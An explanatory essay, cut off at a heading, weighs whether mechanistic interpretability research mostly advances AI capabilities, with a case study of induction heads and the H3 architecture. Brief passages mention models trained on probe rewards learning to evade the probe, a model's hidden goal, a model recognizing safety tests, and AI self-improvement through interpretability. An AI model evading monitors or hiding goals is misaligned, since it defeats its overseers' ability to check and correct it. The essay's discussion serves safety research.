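# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Mostly Advance AI Capabilities? The Evidence and How to Weigh the Tradeoff

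## What mechanistic interpretability is, and what counts as advancing capabilities

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, but they don't write those computations by hand. Training produces them by adjusting the network's internal settings until it performs well. In almost all cases, even the developers can't say afterwards how it does so.

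*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as having knowledge that lets people predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or reach other practical goals, such as finer control or better network design. Its list of aims for the field includes both monitoring for dangerous behaviour and improving training. The same understanding can therefore help make AI safer or more capable, and researchers disagree about which use dominates. Many people take up the work hoping to make powerful AI safe, but some of their colleagues fear that it will mostly help companies build powerful AI sooner.

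### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every position, then compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, as measured by the dot product q·k, the larger the share of the corresponding value that the layer adds at the current position. In "Maria lost her keys because she", attention at "she" can bring over information from "Maria". Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, called attention heads. The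 rest of the layer, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Training determines the weights, the settings that govern all these operations. Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input.

A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as the language of a text or the presence of a legal argument. Researchers found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature each, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. In much recent work, researchers therefore look for features as directions in activation space, meaning patterns across many neurons. A circuit is a set of features or components, along with the weights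 connecting them, that carries out one identifiable piece of computation.

Clock arithmetic gives a small example. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts over at twelve; mathematicians call this modular addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned such sums. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, it did not add and carry as a person might. It had learned a Fourier method, which represents numbers as waves. On a twelve-hour clock the method would go like this:

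1. The network represents each number n by the cosine and sine of the angle 30° × n. Nine becomes 270° and five becomes 150°.
2. Attention brings both numbers to the same position. The network then combines them by the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and its counterpart for sines. The result encodes 420°, which is the same angle as 60°. Angles wrap around by themselves, so no step for carrying is needed.
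3. The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(60° − 30° × c). The score peaks at 1 when c is two.

With a single wave, the neighbouring answers one and three each score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. A second wave that turns five times as fast gives both of them −0.87, so their two scores cancel, while the right answer now totals 2 and no wrong answer exceeds 1. This kind of explanation specifies what each part does, and it can be tested. If the explanation is right, deleting the components that carry those waves should make the model add incorrectly. Researchers are still far from explaining large language models this fully.

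To get something usable from a large model, researchers often settle for less than a whole circuit. Three tools recur throughout the debate: probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. The simplest version computes w·x + b from the activation vector x and converts the result into a probability, with w and b fitted on labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a handful of them. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the amount of the dictionary in use. People, or other models, then work out what each direction responds to. Steering changes the activations, most simply by replacing x with x + αv, where v is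 the direction of some feature and α sets the strength of the change.

### Where alignment ends and capability begins

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do and how cheaply it can do it, regardless of what it is used for. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point to accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. The definition includes cost because a developer who halves the cost of training can spend the savings on a stronger model. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

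A capabilities externality is a gain in capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a researcher trying to improve a model's score on a safety metric. If the new model also scores better on everything else, that extra capability is the externality. They do not treat it as bad in itself, because a more intelligent model avoids some accidents, though it also does more damage in the wrong hands. They ask safety researchers to measure both safety and capabilities and report them together.

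That accounting gets awkward for work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make fluently and confidently. In *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized Google model. They trained probes to identify factual claims in the model's answers and estimate the chance that each was false, using labels from a stronger model that could search the web. When a claim looked doubtful, their pipeline prompted Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes graded the response, and the grade served as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

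Hallucinations fell by 58%. Only 10 points of that came from the trained model writing by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more cautious, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model. The stronger model that produced the training labels also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools, so the 58% partly reflects agreement with one grader. The researchers also audited labels by hand.

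By Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, this looks like a safety gain with almost no externality. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly moved; the largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. But anyone who pays for long factual answers would call a model that makes less than half as many false claims a more capable product. Prasad and colleagues also suggest applying the method to flattery, and to making code less verbose without loss of performance. They spent roughly $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, against a conservative estimate of $344,064 for the stronger model with web search. Cheap rewards for tasks that no program can check would be valuable to any developer, and benchmark scores for one trained model don't measure that value.

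Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right), and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). They count accuracy as a capability and direct safety researchers to the other two. In the hallucination experiment, the model corrected 22% of the false claims that the probes caught, properly retracted 36%, and handled the remaining 42% badly. Corrections belong with accuracy because they require the right fact, while retractions are closer to calibration because they require only a sound estimate of the model's own uncertainty.

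How closely a safety score tracks general capability can depend heavily on the metric. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across a set of chat models. TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among ordinary capability benchmarks. For calibration, one standard measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, reached 95.5% on the same exam. A laboratory that compared its models by Brier score would therefore mostly be measuring accuracy. But these correlations only describe which scores tend to rise together across models, and a particular technique can still improve a safety score without improving anything else.

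### Differential technological development

If so many techniques serve both safety and capabilities, a ban on anything that might advance capabilities would leave safety researchers little to do. Differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper, offers a comparative standard instead. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the paper at length. Bostrom assumed that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. With nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities.

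Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for research funders and regulators, citing low-emission energy as a precedent. They distinguish several kinds of technology worth advancing. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, a defensive technology protects people without modifying it, and a substitute offers similar benefits at lower risk. A probe that monitors a deployed model for deception would count as a safety technology, and an architecture that performed as well as today's but was far easier to understand would count as a substitute.

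Under this principle, research with two uses is judged by how it affects the order in which stronger capabilities and reliable oversight arrive, rather than by whether it helps capabilities at all. A finding that makes models somewhat stronger can be acceptable if it brings reliable oversight forward by more. Bostrom considered developments that advance offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when the work is done by countries one considers responsible. Some critics of interpretability research disagree in the case of AI, because they think alignment needs calendar time that extra staff cannot replace.

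Sandbrink and colleagues say that applying the principle requires the ability to anticipate a technology's effects and to change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. For basic research on neural networks, anticipating the effects is harder, because applications may be years away. Nielsen doubts that even labels such as "defensive" are stable. A missile shield may tempt its owner to strike first because it weakens the other side's power to retaliate, even though it looks defensive. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, since it might help to contain nanotechnology; Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. He concludes that independent people need to re-evaluate such judgements regularly.

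### Four routes to a capability gain

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) described three ways that explaining a network's internals could make models more capable.

The shortest route from interpretability to capabilities is a direct insight, where an attempt to make a network more interpretable also makes it more capable or efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no example when they wrote. The closest case was work on redesigned neurons that made networks easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

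An interpretability result can also give someone else the idea for a capability improvement. The two cases cited are papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) was a core motivation.

Finally, interpretability tools can speed up capabilities work that is already under way. An engineer who could reliably tell whether a network had learned a given concept would need less trial and error to train it in. The essay *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* is sceptical about this route, arguing that engineers already run experiments too quickly for current interpretability tools to help much, though it concedes that tools for visualizing training do shorten the experiment cycle. It also distinguishes improvements within an existing paradigm, such as better-tuned settings, from the discovery of a new paradigm, such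 as a better architecture. Faster tools would mostly lead to improvements within the existing paradigm. A deep insight into how transformers work could lead to a new one, and the essay is less sure that interpretability is harmless in that case.

Up to 2023, there were few known examples of interpretability advancing capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that most capability advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. This did not reassure them much, because they thought interpretability's potential to advance capabilities probably grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. The small number of capability gains might therefore only mean that the field was still immature.

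The Goodfire experiment adds a fourth route, using a model's internals in training. Unlike a faster tool, this doesn't require an engineer to read the probe's output or learn from it, because the output serves directly as the reward. In a comment published with Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Neel Nanda had singled out a similar method, interpretability-assisted training on human feedback. He expected it to easily boost both capabilities and alignment and thought it important to practise, but worried that it might break the interpretability techniques and make failures subtler. A model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to evade it. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probe on a copy of the original model whose weights stayed frozen during training. The model they trained learned the intended behaviour, but they leave open whether this would hold under heavier optimization.

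### Three questions behind one claim

The statement that interpretability "mostly advances capabilities" can mean several things, and people often argue for one of them with evidence about another.

The claim may be about relative size, meaning that a typical finding helps capabilities more than it helps alignment. That is hard to judge because the two gains have no common unit. In the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq said that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it in roughly equal proportion, and that nobody is likely to know in advance which insights will be exceptions.

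The claim may instead be about the net effect on the world, which relative size does not settle. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* says the relevant comparison is with the world in which the researcher does not publish. Suppose a finding cuts training costs by a tenth and also exposes a form of deception that no other method can detect. If a rival laboratory would have found the same saving three months later, the lasting harm is small, even if the saving looks large beside the safety result. Hobbhahn and Chan move between the two claims. They call publication robustly positive so long as it does not advance capabilities more than alignment, then allow that it could still be worthwhile despite advancing capabilities if deception is the decisive danger and only knowledge of a model's internals can reveal it.

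Finally, a project can do more good than harm and still be the wrong choice if the researcher could do something better. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and to ask what one more person would add. Nanda judged interpretability far better on net than most capabilities work, which favours it for anyone who would otherwise work on capabilities. A commenter on the same post, who supervises students at the University of Melbourne, made a similar case for recruiting academics, arguing that they will publish something anyway and that even dual-use interpretability work is better than more ordinary machine-learning papers. Someone who could instead spend the year on a safety problem with no obvious commercial value has a stronger alternative, and might reasonably turn down a project that those academics should accept.

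## Why exploratory work might help capabilities more than alignment

A researcher choosing between projects like these has to guess who will use the results. This is hardest for exploratory interpretability, which studies how a network works in general without focusing on a particular safety problem, because nearly anyone who trains neural networks might use its findings. Targeted interpretability studies a model's internals to answer a specific safety question, such as whether the model is lying.

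In 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that exploratory findings will mostly advance capabilities. The comment was on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3, a language-model design whose creators drew on Anthropic's study of induction heads. The post's author was unsure whether publishing interpretability research was worth the risk, but the commenter thought the field as a whole was net harmful.

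### The argument from ease and numbers

The commenter argued that people can use any interpretability advance for either capabilities or alignment, but that alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. The commenter therefore expected that even a finding that would do more good than harm if the two fields were equal in size and difficulty would mainly serve capabilities.

As evidence, the commenter compared two research programmes. Anthropic's transformer circuits work, including the study of induction heads, aimed to understand transformers and their training in general. All the capabilities papers that used interpretability seemed to rely on this work. A group called Team Shard had studied only models' values and had produced activation additions, a form of steering. This was the only new alignment method that the commenter could trace to interpretability. The commenter suggested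 that broad research turns up whatever is easiest to find, so if capabilities is the easier field, most of the easy findings will be about capabilities.

Two programmes are weak evidence for a general rule, and other people in the discussion added cases. One was inference-time intervention, a steering method that computes its direction from many examples, whereas activation additions use a single pair. A participant recalled that it was inspired by work on Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. That work was exploratory research into whether a model trained only on lists of moves had formed an internal representation of the board. So at least one alignment technique seems to have come from the kind of work that the commenter distrusted.

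The commenter proposed studying the values of models, or other parts that bear directly on alignment. A targeted project could still be theoretical and might never find an application, but any application would have to be for alignment, and the researcher would have to be able to predict roughly what it would look like. Researchers could explore widely as long as they reported only results relevant to their chosen problem.

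By that standard, some of the field's most prized goals look dangerous. One is solving superposition, in which a network represents more features in its activations than it has neurons. The commenter expected a solution to help alignment considerably in the short term, but to do net harm if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is still far off. Presumably a longer wait would give capabilities researchers more time to exploit it. The commenter also worried about research that locates optimization algorithms inside networks, and wanted the findings shared only with the labs' alignment teams and with outside researchers who would keep them from capabilities developers.

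Research on a safety-related topic can still have unsafe results. Another participant worried that studying when language models show situational awareness could help someone make that awareness much stronger. Situational awareness is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A sceptic answered that behavioural tests would probably teach people the same thing more easily, which left it unclear what mechanistic work would add.

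Others thought the comparison with Team Shard was unfair. People doing exploratory work often want to understand models thoroughly, and most aren't trying to fix a specific problem in today's systems. One participant said that a critic should argue that this understanding is out of reach, that current work isn't leading to it, or that it would be useless. The original commenter accepted that alignment benefits might come later, but expected large capability gains before and alongside them, and doubted that the benefits would make up for those gains.

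### Counting uses and weighing them

The argument leaves a lot open, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, and each capabilities researcher is twice as likely as an alignment researcher to find a use for a new interpretability result. The result would then have 10 × 2 = 20 capabilities uses for every alignment use. If we only count uses, the commenter is right by a wide margin.

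Suppose the average capabilities use does v times as much harm as the average alignment use does good. Total harm is then 20 × v times total benefit. If v is one fiftieth, that ratio is 0.4, so the result does two and a half times as much good as harm. Harm and benefit are equal when v is one twentieth.

A capabilities use might matter so little because it has many substitutes. One reply to the comment pointed out that a field can be easy because it offers many ways to succeed, in which case one more may add nothing. A team trying to cut training costs may already have thirty untried ideas, whereas if nobody has a reliable method of catching a deceptive model, the first workable one could be hugely valuable. Ease therefore raises the number of capabilities uses but lowers the value of each, and the commenter's argument counts only the first effect. The replier took no side on the overall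 question, and allowed that alignment might be so hard that most interpretability is useless for it. In that case, there would be almost no benefit to offset even a small harm.

The imbalance in numbers is just as ambiguous. In the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant took it as a reason to publish, because with so few people working on interpretability and so many on capabilities, sharing results does a lot for relative progress. In the invented example, suppose every use saves one person a year of work. Relative to the size of its field, a capabilities use then contributes a tenth as much as an alignment use. Since there are ten times as many people in capabilities, headcount cancels out and only the factor of two for ease remains. Substitutes would have to remove half the value of each capabilities use for harm and benefit to balance,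 and four fifths of it to bring the ratio of harm to benefit down to 0.4. This assumes that speeding up both fields by the same percentage does equal good and harm, which people who think alignment needs a fixed amount of calendar time would reject.

An average can also hide rare, very large effects. Hobbhahn and Chan expect most findings to lead to no major advance and a few to matter enormously, such as a breakthrough on superposition that cuts the compute transformers need tenfold. If one capabilities use in a thousand did as much harm as fifty alignment uses do good, v would rise from 0.02 to about 0.07, and the ratio from 0.4 to 1.4. A run of harmless publications would be weak evidence about this risk, since it probably wouldn't include the exceptional case. Benefits can be just as concentrated in a few findings, and Hobbhahn and Chan concede that this makes the point hard to apply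 in practice.

People also disagree about how often interpretability has produced important capability gains. One participant in the H3 discussion knew of no case that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts lists several in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus devised a method for tracing a network's response back to parts of an image, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Potts counts such improvements as a benefit of interpretability.

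The alignment benefits may not last, either. In a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor said that capabilities research uses up the slack that interpretability tries to create. Researchers come to understand a network a little better, someone uses that knowledge to design a better architecture or train a larger model, and the result is a more complicated network that nobody understands yet.

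### Do interpretable models perform worse?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, observed in an opinion published with Hobbhahn and Chan's post that many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task. His examples included bottlenecks, which force information through a narrow channel, and disentanglement, which tries to give each factor in the data its own representation. A capabilities team has little reason to copy a change that lowers performance. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a more recent statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports some progress on models built to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

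Casper's point covers techniques that alter a model. Exploratory researchers mostly study already trained models, and learning from a paper how attention heads copy text doesn't reduce a model's performance. Casper also allowed for exceptions, such as model editing and some architectures. Hobbhahn and Chan describe a possible exception in which solving superposition makes transformers both cheaper and more interpretable. They think this might be better than getting stronger models through scale and trial and error, though they expect developers would soon modify the new architecture in ways that make it opaque again.

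### What exploration turns up

Targeted research can only address problems that somebody has already thought of. One person who replied to the 2023 comment agreed that it may solve those problems faster and with fewer resources, but argued that ambitious work is more likely to help with problems nobody has anticipated.

The evidence at the time gave this limited support. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published a month before the H3 post, objected that interpretability researchers mostly explain phenomena after someone has discovered them by other means. People noticed grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples abruptly learns to handle new ones, before anyone analysed its internals. Behavioural tests, in which a model had to copy random sequences, also revealed that language models suddenly gain the ability to continue repeated patterns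 during training. Interpretability research added the finding that induction heads formed at the same time.

Google DeepMind's team has since pointed to discoveries that did come from examining models' internals. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers found that models represent which people and things they know facts about, and that models sometimes plan ahead without writing the plan down. They also extracted a hidden goal from a model. But the team now thinks that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. For example, when Anthropic tried to stop its Sonnet 4.5 model from recognizing safety tests, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which sparse autoencoders did not beat.

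The team has moved from complete reverse-engineering to focused projects, each built around a task that measures progress. It still recommends some exploration, but aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that can validate the result. Its main complaint about the older approach is that progress was slow, which is a reason to prefer targeted work even for researchers who don't worry about capabilities.

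A measurable safety task would not always satisfy the 2023 commenter, though, because product teams want progress on some of the same tasks, as Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations showed. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which criticizes the new approach, says researchers should be honest about whether they are trying to understand the model or improve a metric. If they are trying to improve a metric, the effect on capabilities depends largely on who else wants to improve it.

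### One tech tree

Targeting research helps only if some findings help alignment much more than capabilities, and if researchers can tell in advance which ones. Lucius Bushnaq claims that the two benefits are roughly proportional. If he is right, there are few such findings.

He thinks alignment probably requires researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, with no training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Developers found today's architectures mostly through guesswork, and he sees little sign that these are close to the best that the hardware and data allow. Researchers who understood models that well would therefore have a good chance of finding much better architectures.

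Bushnaq describes alignment and capabilities as parts of one tech tree, a term from strategy games for a chart of which inventions must come before others. Just as physicists could not neatly divide quantum mechanics into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors, he expects no neat division between building a powerful AI and aiming it at a chosen goal. He thinks aiming is probably harder, so he expects whoever solves alignment to have worked out most of what goes into building a powerful AI.

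If the benefit to alignment and the harm through capabilities were both strictly proportional to understanding, researchers would have few options. If u measures understanding, the benefit is a × u, the harm is c × u, and the difference is (a − c) × u. More understanding increases the size of the difference but never changes its sign. Choosing a better topic doesn't help, because every topic has the same a and c. Researchers can still control who learns the result, and Bushnaq suggested vetting and confidentiality agreements so that organizations could share such work with some security.

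He presents the relationship as rough, though, and supports it mainly by analogy. Others expect more variation. Casper thinks different types of interpretability probably have very different implications for safety and for risky capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights riskier than detection methods such as probes, which rarely lead to new architectures. In work on superposition, they worry less about a sparse coding scheme than about a fundamental insight that would let people decode features everywhere in a transformer. Neel Nanda expects the two kinds of value to be "pretty correlated" if the field's ambitions succeed, and wants to know which research directions push much harder on capabilities. If the two are only correlated, the commenter's remedy could still work as long as researchers can recognize the exceptions before they publish. Bushnaq thinks they would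 often find out only years later.

### Commercial demand

Demand may also influence which findings researchers look for in the first place. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer plex, compares interpretability with the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one in a Soviet city. The Apollo scientists could see themselves as part of a great scientific endeavour, and plex wondered how much more enthusiastic that made them.

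On this view, interpretability researchers believe they are working to save the world while they build tools that labs will reuse in better products. Even partial knowledge of its models' internals could help a lab remove inefficiencies and evaluate capability advances more accurately. The lab therefore has a commercial reason to attract idealistic people into this kind of safety work, and many training programmes prepare them for the resulting well-paid, prestigious jobs. plex advises researchers to ask "Who will cite my work?" and to distrust their ability to imagine good uses for it. In the invented example, the twofold difference in ease would grow over time as safety researchers drifted towards topics that capabilities teams can use.

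The analogy explains how this could happen but gives little evidence that it does. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post had already argued about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities. One guessed that it was. Another doubted that managers set the team's research directions and thought any influence came through hiring and company culture. The first then described a subtler pressure: researchers want to impress the people around them, who are most excited by work that improves capabilities.

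Companies have both motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that interpretability might succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful, which he sees as a chance to steer the technology. Goodfire's stated aim in *Intentional design*, by contrast, is to use interpretability tools to shape training itself. In a later review of the rocket essay, plex stood by its main claim but noted that readers had offered other explanations for interpretability's popularity, namely that it prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs and that labs find it easy to evaluate because it is close to what they already do well. Both would draw researchers into the field even if no lab ever reused a finding.

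### How much any of this matters

Richard Ngo, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan also collected, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He considered the worry about capabilities such a low priority that he assumed its supporters were mostly following a moral rule rather than estimating consequences. Even for people who care about such rules, he thought other issues were much more important, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI labs.

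Casper also suspected that mechanistic interpretability might not matter much to engineers working on either capabilities or alignment, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. He noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and which many regard as alignment research, was already changing the world. The ratio of 0.4 in the invented example doesn't address this objection, because it doesn't show whether a finding's effects are tiny or enormous. More recent sceptics have made a similar case about the benefits. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* cites more than a decade of effort as a reason to doubt that detailed reverse-engineering will let people control AI systems.

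Even if past effects were small, later ones could be larger, particularly if AI systems start doing the research. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* raised this possibility in July 2023, after researchers had used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2. It warned that a model that could explain its own neurons and also write code might improve itself rapidly. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* sketches how a model could learn something from experiments or from its users, use interpretability research to work out which weights to adjust, and adjust them. Its author admits to speculating, but expects future models to make better use of interpretability than people can, and suspects that this favours catastrophic misalignment over defence. If models do become better than people at using interpretability, the number of human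 researchers in each field will matter less than how developers divide their AI systems' time between capabilities and alignment.

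## Induction heads and the design of new language models

The argument that exploratory findings mostly advance capabilities began with one case. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads. Within a year, two overlapping teams, based mainly at Stanford, had drawn on it to design language models that use little or no attention. This is the best-documented route from an interpretability finding to a capabilities paper, because both teams recorded what they had borrowed and measured the resulting gains.

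### How an induction head copies

Suppose a language model reads the sequence A 4 B 7 C 2 A and has to predict the next token. The sensible answer is 4, because 4 followed A the first time. Researchers call this task associative recall. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find the answer in the sequence itself instead of memorizing that A goes with 4.

A transformer can do this with two attention heads in different layers:

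1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position that holds 4 now also carries the information that A came before it, and the position that holds 7 carries the same information about B.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, makes its query from the current token, A. It makes its keys from the copied information, so the query matches the key at the position that holds 4.
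3. The induction head copies the value from that position, which raises the score of 4 as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. In ordinary text, it helps a model complete names that have already come up. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the models were better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

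### What the 2022 study showed

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, besides copying names, might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. This ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They thought induction heads could explain it because, in large models, the heads seemed to match similar tokens as well as identical ones. A pattern in one sentence could then guide predictions in another that resembled it.

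"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a passage with its error at the 50th. Early in training, the error at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training, the gap grew to about 0.4 nats, and it then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which have no earlier head to supply the copied information, never formed them and never learned much from context.

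The timing could be a coincidence of a particular kind. Perhaps models learn at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The researchers therefore changed the architecture. They blended each position's key with the key before it:

new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_{j−1}

Each head learned its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1. The blended key replaces the earlier head, so a single layer should be enough to form an induction head. One-layer models did start to learn from context, and deeper models started sooner than they had without blended keys.

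The researchers also removed individual attention heads from trained models and found that, in small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, so the evidence for those models remained correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on somewhat larger models. With all their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, did no better than chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads at random made little difference. These results support the causal claim for one artificial task, but they don't show that induction heads account for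 most in-context learning.

Researchers have also begun to explain how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the model's weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, and found that three of those account for how an induction head emerges. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

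Olsson and colleagues had safety in mind. They worried that dangerous behaviour might also emerge abruptly during training, and that long contexts make a model's behaviour harder to predict. The next prominent use of their work was an attempt to design a more efficient language model.

### What state space models lacked

Attention compares each position with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the length of the text. A state space model keeps a running summary instead. At step i it combines its previous state x_{i−1} with the new input u_i, and then computes an output y_i from the result:

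x_i = F x_{i−1} + G u_i

y_i = H x_i + J u_i

Training determines the matrices F, G, H and J. The state stays the same size however long the text becomes, so the model can produce each new token without reprocessing the earlier text. By 2022, state space models were excellent at audio and other time series but clearly worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears in a sequence and again at the end, and the model must supply the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model must keep track of several pairs. They trained two-layer models on each test, changing only the component that moves information between positions. The components included two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, and a new one,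 H3.

| Component | Induction-head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities. They could not reliably store the token that came after a particular event, and they could not compare tokens from different parts of the sequence. H3 adds both. Like attention, it computes queries, keys and values, which it then combines as follows:

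output = query × memory(delay(key) × value)

The delay is a state space model whose matrix F shifts everything by one position. The memory is a second state space model, which in the simplest case keeps a running total. The table below simplifies a construction from the paper's appendix and follows the part of an H3 layer that deals with A.

| Input | A | 4 | B | 7 | C | 2 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
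| Delayed key (1 if the previous token was A) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Delayed key × value | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Query (1 if the current token is A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The delayed key plays the same part as the earlier head in a transformer's induction circuit, and as the blended key in the Anthropic experiment, so the two papers share more than a test. But the H3 team took the multiplications from linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less compute, and noted that they resembled the gates in recurrent networks from the 1990s.

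H3 also did better than other state space models on ordinary text. The researchers trained models with about 125 million parameters on web pages and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces, 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers and ten H3 layers beat the transformer with a score of 19.6.

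The hybrid kept its lead in larger models. With 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. H3 without any attention was much weaker on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Its 125-million-parameter version averaged 40.4% with no worked examples, compared with 53.9% for the hybrid and 50.8% for GPT-Neo.

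Part of the paper's contribution was unrelated to induction heads. State space models had been slow in practice because they used graphics chips inefficiently. The team fixed this with FlashConv, an algorithm based on classical signal processing and earlier work on speeding up attention. It can accelerate any state space model.

### Hyena and the cost of long texts

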